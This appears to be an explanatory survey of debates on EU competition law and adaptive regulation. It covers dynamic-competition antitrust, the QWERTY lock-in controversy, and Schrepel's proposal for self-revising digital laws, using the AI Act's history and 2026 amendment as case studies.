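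Lianos's examples include pricing algorithms. In 2015 the economist Bruno Salcedo modelled firms whose algorithms respond to market conditions, stay fixed for a short time and can be decoded by rivals. If the firms can also revise their algorithms later, every long-run equilibrium in the model gives them monopoly profits. Lianos regards such collusion as a threat that authorities can foresee and address before it does damage.

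The two positions are partly compatible because they concern different people's uncertainty. Lianos worries about what authorities do not know, while Petit and Schrepel want dominant firms to remain uncertain. An authority could act early to keep a dominant firm uncertain, and Schrepel says that early action can be lighter where returns increase. The positions conflict when the untested practice belongs to a newcomer, because a precautionary authority might stop a product that would have unsettled the market leader.

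### Is harmful lock-in common?

Petit and Schrepel's case for intervening in markets with increasing returns depends partly on how often lock-in does harm. Their examples include VHS video over Betamax, light-water nuclear reactors over gas-cooled ones, and the QWERTY keyboard over a layout designed by August Dvorak.

In 1985, the economic historian Paul David made QWERTY a famous example in economics. In his account, typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew how to use them. By the time Dvorak's layout appeared in the 1930s, a typist or an office had little reason to switch unless others did too. David cited US Navy experiments in which the faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. His explanation, like Arthur's model, doesn't require anyone to have chosen foolishly.

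In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the story in *The Fable of the Keys*. They found the Navy study badly designed and suspected that Dvorak had been involved in it. They preferred a 1956 study for the US government by Earle Strong, who retrained ten typists on Dvorak's keyboard. The typists needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Strong then gave them further practice alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, a large employer could have profited from it without waiting for anyone else.

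This seriously weakened QWERTY as evidence that markets get stuck with much worse products, but it did not refute Arthur's result that they can. David later replied that path dependence is a claim about how history shapes an outcome, not about whether the outcome is inefficient.

Later evidence has not settled how common the harm is. In 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan published laboratory experiments in which people chose between two competing platforms and never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a head start. But a small group in a laboratory can coordinate far more easily than millions of users.

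Petit and Schrepel's newer examples are also mixed evidence for lock-in. They present the long dominance of the USB-A plug over the faster USB-C as a case of it. USB-C has since spread widely, and the EU has required it on new phones since December 2024. Sceptics of lock-in can argue that the better standard was winning anyway, and believers that it needed a law.

These stories are also less useful to a court because nobody owned QWERTY, so there was no dominant firm to sue. A judge has to decide whether a particular company has locked its users in. In the American Express case, the US Supreme Court treated growth in card payments as a sign of competition. Petit and Schrepel would have asked whether American Express benefited disproportionately from that growth because of lock-in. This is a sensible question, but a company with a better card would also gain more than its share. The court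 would need evidence that customers who prefer a rival's card stay with American Express because everyone else does.

Petit and Schrepel focus on uncertainty so that judges do not have to decide which product is better. But if Liebowitz and Margolis are right that the winning product is usually a good one, unsettling locked-in markets would often make users worse off, at least for a while.

### Can firms predict what the law forbids?

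Since the 1960s, most scholars of EU competition law have preferred to judge conduct case by case, according to its economic effects. Stones (2021), in *Why Should Competition Lawyers Care about the Formal Rule of Law?*, argues for giving more weight to rules that firms can understand in advance and that apply to everyone equally. Clear limits leave people free to act within them, make it fairer to blame those who cross them, and help firms plan. Although Stones was reviewing a book by Bruce Wardhaugh, the argument applies especially strongly to Schrepel's approach.

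A firm considering an exclusive contract can apply the freeze-or-shake test to its own plans only if it can foresee whether its rivals will respond with something new. A firm that could foresee this would not face the uncertainty that the test is meant to protect. Petit and Schrepel's distinction between uncertain profits and unclear rules does not solve this problem, because a firm that cannot foresee the market's response cannot know what their test allows.

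Šmejkal, who is sympathetic to them, shares this concern. Because their approach treats increasing and diminishing returns differently, quickly buying a promising start-up could be lawful at one time and unlawful at another.

Šmejkal's other example is self-preferencing, in which a platform ranks its own products above its rivals'. The Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms from doing this, whereas a 2019 EU regulation only requires platforms to disclose how they rank products. He suspects that some self-preferencing spurs rivals to do better, so disclosure might keep the market more dynamic than a ban would. Authorities would need elaborate models of several markets at once to find out which kinds have this effect, and he doubts that the results would be quick or predictable. For now he considers complexity-based antitrust a research agenda, and he concedes that the EU's simpler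 rules "may not be a mistake at all".

Present law is not very certain either. Šmejkal notes that many cases have already become battles between experts, and Stones treats clear, general rules as an ideal that a legal system approaches by degrees. Some scholars would move closer to that ideal by using economics to write presumptions and structured tests, instead of analyzing every case from scratch.

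Petit and Schrepel could do the same with their proposed remedy for iTunes, which protects compatibility that outsiders have achieved using public information. It would work as a general rule, and a company could follow it without forecasting the future of its industry. Šmejkal likewise expects that, with experience, authorities could ban some lock-in practices outright and examine others, such as self-preferencing, case by case.

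Petit, Schrepel and Heiden (2026), in *Situating the Dynamic Competition Approach*, describe a body of work on competition through technology that aims to make antitrust more accurate "without sacrificing administrability". Narrow rules like the one on compatibility would come much closer to that aim than a general inquiry into whether a market has frozen.

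## Schrepel's case for regulation that revises itself

A narrow rule like the one on compatibility is easy to follow, but a change in technology can make it useless. Legislators often try to prevent this by drafting rules broadly, hoping they will fit later technology without amendment. Schrepel calls this future-proof regulation. In *Adaptive Regulation* (2026), he argues that it fails in digital markets and proposes adaptive regulation instead, which consists of rules with built-in ways to observe their effects, trigger a review and revise them.

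Broad drafting works for new versions of a familiar thing, so a law on motor vehicles can cover electric cars without amendment. Schrepel thinks it fails when a technology undermines the categories the law relies on. He accepts that some principles, such as the ban on slavery, should be permanent, but he does not include technical rules for digital markets among them.

### Eight laws and fourteen criteria

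To find out how adaptive EU law already is, Schrepel examined eight laws on the digital economy adopted from 2022 to 2024. The Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act deal mainly with online platforms, and the Data Governance Act and Data Act with access to data. The others are the AI Act, the Chips Act on semiconductors, the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of digital products, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which protects financial firms against IT failures. He checked each law against fourteen criteria in four groups:

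| Group | What Schrepel looked for | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A duty to collect data; real-time data; machine-readable formats | Reporting duties | Real-time and machine-readable data |
| Triggers | Defined indicators; review dates; whether review is mandatory | Reviews every three to five years | Indicators that say when to revise |
| Means of change | The procedure; areas open to secondary rules; which parts can change; whether rules can loosen as well as tighten | Freedom to reopen any part through new legislation | A quick way to change core definitions |
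| Institutional learning | A body that proposes changes; who can start a revision; consultation; impact assessment | Advisory bodies | Initiators other than the European Commission |

About 75% of the laws require some data collection on their effects, according to Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), a shorter version of the study. But the data mostly arrive in annual reports, and the Cyber Resilience Act's first review is not due until 2030. Many of the laws also let the Commission, the EU's executive, adopt delegated and implementing acts, which are secondary rules that supplement or apply a law without a new vote on the whole of it. These acts are quicker to adopt than legislation but cannot alter a law's essential elements.

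Three laws stand out for their arrangements for learning. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms give regulators access to data through APIs, which let one computer system query another. When platforms restrict users, they must also file the decision in a machine-readable database. The Chips Act lists indicators, such as small firms' participation and the amount of venture capital, and a public body reports on them every year. The AI Act has the most elaborate arrangements. The Commission must review the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and a board of member states' representatives can recommend amendments.

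The first two do less than they appear to. A database of platforms' decisions records how platforms behave, but it doesn't show whether the law has made anyone better off. And as Schrepel points out, no one has to reconsider the Chips Act, whatever its indicators show.

### Four design principles

Schrepel's remedy starts with modular rules. Each law would state which of its provisions are essential. Core definitions and fundamental rights would change only through legislation, while technical standards and procedures could change faster.

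Next, Schrepel proposes what he calls distributed sensing. Regulators would have to collect data on all the main functions of a law, in machine-readable form and, in fast-moving markets, in real time. He adds that this is fairer to companies, because a report that no regulator can process burdens them without any benefit.

He would also require a review when an indicator crossed a threshold, an emergency occurred or a set date arrived. Scheduled reviews might take place every year for technical annexes, every three years for operating rules and every five for the core of the law. At each of these, officials would have to propose a change or explain why they wanted none. National authorities could demand reviews too.

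Finally, each law would have an expert body as its institutional memory, and a coordination board would watch for conflicts between laws. A public log would record each revision, what triggered it, and the reasons for it. Schrepel thinks this matters most for laws like the Digital Markets Act, which forbid conduct in advance and so leave fewer court cases to learn from. He would even let that law's expert body issue binding recommendations. Those recommendations probably could not require the Commission to propose legislation, since the EU treaties leave that decision to it.

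Schrepel supports these principles with analogies from complexity science. Organisms keep their core functions stable while other parts adapt, and systems with several ways to perform the same function keep working when one fails. The analogies are a source of ideas, but they do not show that a particular threshold or board would work.

### From a petition to a revision

Schrepel's most concrete trigger is a petition by member states with at least 35% of the EU's population. On current figures, Germany, France and the Netherlands could file one alone, while the 22 states smaller than Poland would together fall just short.

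Suppose that the AI Act included this trigger and that chatbots offering emotional support began to harm users. One member state has already asked whether such chatbots should count as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Schrepel wants providers of high-risk systems to keep a data channel open to national authorities. But most of these chatbots are not on the high-risk list, so the channel would not cover them, and authorities would have to rely on complaints and press reports. Such sensors generally have this weakness, because new dangers often appear outside the categories that regulators already watch.

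If enough states were convinced, they would file the petition, and the Commission would have to open a review and then either propose a change or publish its reasons for refusing. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list by delegated act, but only within the eight areas named in the Act and only if the risk is at least equal to that of uses already listed. If the chatbots fitted none of those areas, the EU would need new legislation. The petition would start the process sooner but would not speed up the legislation, which is the slowest step.

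The Digital Markets Act already contains a milder version of this trigger. Three member states can ask the Commission to investigate whether the law should cover new services or practices. Schrepel finds that only the Commission can start a revision. This is true of the formal proposal, but it understates the influence national governments already have.

### Did ChatGPT break the AI Act?

The AI Act is Schrepel's main evidence against future-proof rules. The Commission's draft of April 2021 classified AI systems by purpose and set strict duties for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis. The model behind ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, fitted no single category because it could discuss a diagnosis, write a poem or produce software. The European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models. Schrepel concludes that no interpretation could have made the original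 design work, and that the EU could fix it only because the Act was still a draft.

Uuk (2026) gives a different history in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and helped shape these provisions. The institute and others warned of the gap in August 2021. The Slovenian presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, raised it that November, and France pursued it in 2022. By late 2022 the governments had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. In Uuk's account, the problem was already familiar, and ChatGPT made it impossible to ignore.

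Uuk has a stake in this account, but the dates are evidence against Schrepel's claim that "emergence defeats prediction", because people identified this gap fifteen months before ChatGPT's release. Schrepel's point about timing is unaffected, since all these changes came before the Act became law. Uuk's best example of later flexibility is the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that providers can use to show compliance. The EU can update the code without amending the Act, but updates can change only how providers meet their duties, not which companies have them.

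Schrepel's example also does not support his case for faster procedures. He says ChatGPT undermined the Act's basic design, but his modular rules would reserve changes to a law's core for ordinary legislation, so the faster procedures would not have fixed that problem. Better monitoring might have revealed it earlier, but by Uuk's account lawmakers already knew.

### Pausing and amending the Act

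In 2025 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause on the AI Act. Schrepel replied in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, that a delay would leave the Act's rules as rigid as before. He wanted the Act to require monitoring of its effects and to set thresholds, such as a number of incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies, above which the EU would have to revise it.

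The European Commission proposed amending the Act on 19 November 2025, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028. The amendment also added prohibitions concerning sexual deepfakes made without consent, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports.

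In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) judges the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU mainly gave itself more time. This resembles Schrepel's warning, but Raposo objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, while Schrepel objects that it adapts too little.

The delay supports Schrepel in one respect, because postponing the rules also postpones the evidence for judging them. National governments told the Commission that they could not yet judge the high-risk list because the rules on it did not apply. The amendment also moved the deadline for national regulatory sandboxes to August 2027, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026). Sandboxes are supervised settings in which companies try out new systems, and reports on them must include lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the Act.

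But the amendment also weakens Schrepel's claim that EU laws become fixed once adopted. Legislators took about eight months to change a law already in force, without any of his triggers. They did not change its basic classification, however, so the episode offers little evidence of how quickly they could replace a design that had failed.

### Objections and replies

Schrepel warns that constantly changing rules would make it harder for companies to plan and would discourage innovation. He therefore proposes making the revision process predictable, so that companies would know when reviews were due, which indicators mattered and how a rule could change. He notes that EU law's requirement that people be able to know their obligations does not prevent those obligations from changing.

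This is enough for anyone who can adjust quickly, such as a driver who reads this month's speed limit on a sign. A company that needs two years to build a product must know which rule will apply at launch, and it can't learn that from the date of the next review. Long transition periods would help, but the rules would then adapt more slowly. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes the AI Act as a permanent experiment and therefore less stable, and it also raises the question of who bears the uncertainty. The public bears part of it, because people have to live with a rule that proves too weak until somebody corrects it.

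Small firms have fewer lawyers to follow each change in the law. Schrepel replies that outdated rules are costly too, that laws can exempt small firms or give them simpler forms, and that an adaptive law can loosen its requirements as well as tighten them. The strength of the last reply depends on how often reviews loosen requirements. In the Commission's consultation for the AI Act's first review, most respondents did not support removing any use from the lists of banned and high-risk uses.

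A more basic objection is that governments should sometimes leave a new technology unregulated. Schrepel takes this seriously and notes that the EU legislated on general-purpose AI barely two years after such models reached the market. He treats the eight laws as given because European politicians show no sign that they will stop legislating, and he argues that early rules do less damage if officials can correct them. But the promise of correction may also make it easier to pass a law before anyone understands the problem.

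The hardest objection is that companies that never start because of a rule leave no data. Schrepel suggests comparing countries with different rules, asking investors about projects they dropped, and exempting some companies in sandboxes to see what they build. He concedes that these methods only reduce the problem. He would also monitor whether the number of new companies departs from its historical range, though that number may fall because of interest rates or a recession. He is right that imperfect monitoring is usually better than none. Still, a system that reacts automatically to measurable harms will tend to tighten rules that reduce innovation in ways that are hard to detect.

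### What the scores measure

Schrepel's study scores the text of laws, so a law can score well but work poorly in practice. The AI Act requires the Commission to assess the lists of banned and high-risk uses once a year after the Act's entry into force in August 2024. The first report came out in May 2026, but its incident data ended in May 2025. The Commission had collected 3,791 incidents, mainly from a database built on press coverage, and many of the descriptions were too short to classify with confidence. Most of the member states it consulted thought it was too early to change the lists.

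The review did find one clear gap. The Act did not ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. Legislators added these prohibitions two months later through ordinary legislation, in an amendment they were already negotiating when the report appeared. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the amendment's stated reasons, which refer to experience gathered from implementing parts of the Act, so officials can evidently learn from such experience without a formal trigger.

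The EU treaties let the Commission propose an amendment to any EU law at any time. Schrepel overlooks this when he says that the review clauses of the Chips Act and Cyber Resilience Act do not empower the Commission to propose amendments, and concludes that only secondary rules can adapt these laws. His finding that the Commission holds the initiative in all eight laws also follows from the treaties, so it reflects the EU's constitution more than the drafting of the laws. A review clause could still require the Commission to respond to a petition by a fixed date.

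The shorter version of the study contains two mistakes about the AI Act. It states that the Commission can add high-risk uses but not remove them, when the Act allows both. It also states that the Commission "may" propose amendments in response to new technology, but the wording in the European Commission's *Article 112* is "shall, if necessary". Because the Commission decides what is necessary, Schrepel's broader complaint about discretion still holds, but the Act is somewhat more adaptive than he says.

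### Can companies game the indicators?

Complexity science itself suggests a problem with automatic triggers, because companies respond to the rules that govern them. If a law must loosen once compliance costs exceed 3% of small firms' revenue, firms have a reason to classify ordinary legal and engineering work as compliance. If it must tighten after 100 reported incidents, providers have a reason to describe some incidents as technical faults. An agency that wants to avoid a review can also define incidents narrowly.

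Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, raise the related concern that companies may withhold test results that could incriminate them, and suggest using early results for learning rather than penalties. This fits poorly with Schrepel's plan to send data on high-risk systems directly to national enforcers, since the same data could lead to a fine. Audits and several independent indicators would make cheating harder, but they would also make the system more expensive. A threshold that forces a public review would be safer than one that changes a rule automatically, and most of Schrepel's examples only force a review.

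### Other proposals for regulatory learning

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues draw on Schrepel's study and focus on the quality of the evidence. They want companies, regulators and certification bodies to test AI systems with shared software, definitions and machine-readable reports. Otherwise, two laboratories may use the same word for different measures of fairness, and nobody can combine their results. They also warn that large companies can dominate the bodies that write technical standards, and that better data will not remove politics from the decision to revise a law.

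Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, identify nine levels of learning, including the training of individual staff, enforcement in particular industries and the legislative review of the Act. They recommend open data so that lessons learned at one level reach the others. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser want institutions that also improve their own methods of learning. They recall that when steam trains were new, officials worried about passengers suffocating at speed and neglected exploding boilers. Choosing an indicator too early could likewise commit regulators permanently to tracking the wrong risk.

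These proposals do less than Schrepel's to make officials act on what they learn, but they address the shortage of good evidence that hampered the AI Act's first review. A trigger based on poor data would start reviews at the wrong times, so it would make sense to build the shared tests first and add thresholds once regulators know what normal results look like.

Schrepel's latest case study concerns coordination between laws. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would regulate manipulative design and other practices aimed at consumers. In *Heeere's the Digital Fairness Act!*, Schrepel (2026) compared the proposal with 34 existing EU instruments. He counted six enforcement routes for the proposal's article on addictive design, involving 88 national bodies, though no single company faces all six. The proposal also refers sixteen times to texts that the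 EU has not yet adopted. He fears that companies unsure which rule applies may abandon lawful practices, but nobody can test this prediction before the law takes effect. If each of these laws also revised itself, keeping them consistent would be even harder, and Schrepel's coordination board could only propose adjustments.
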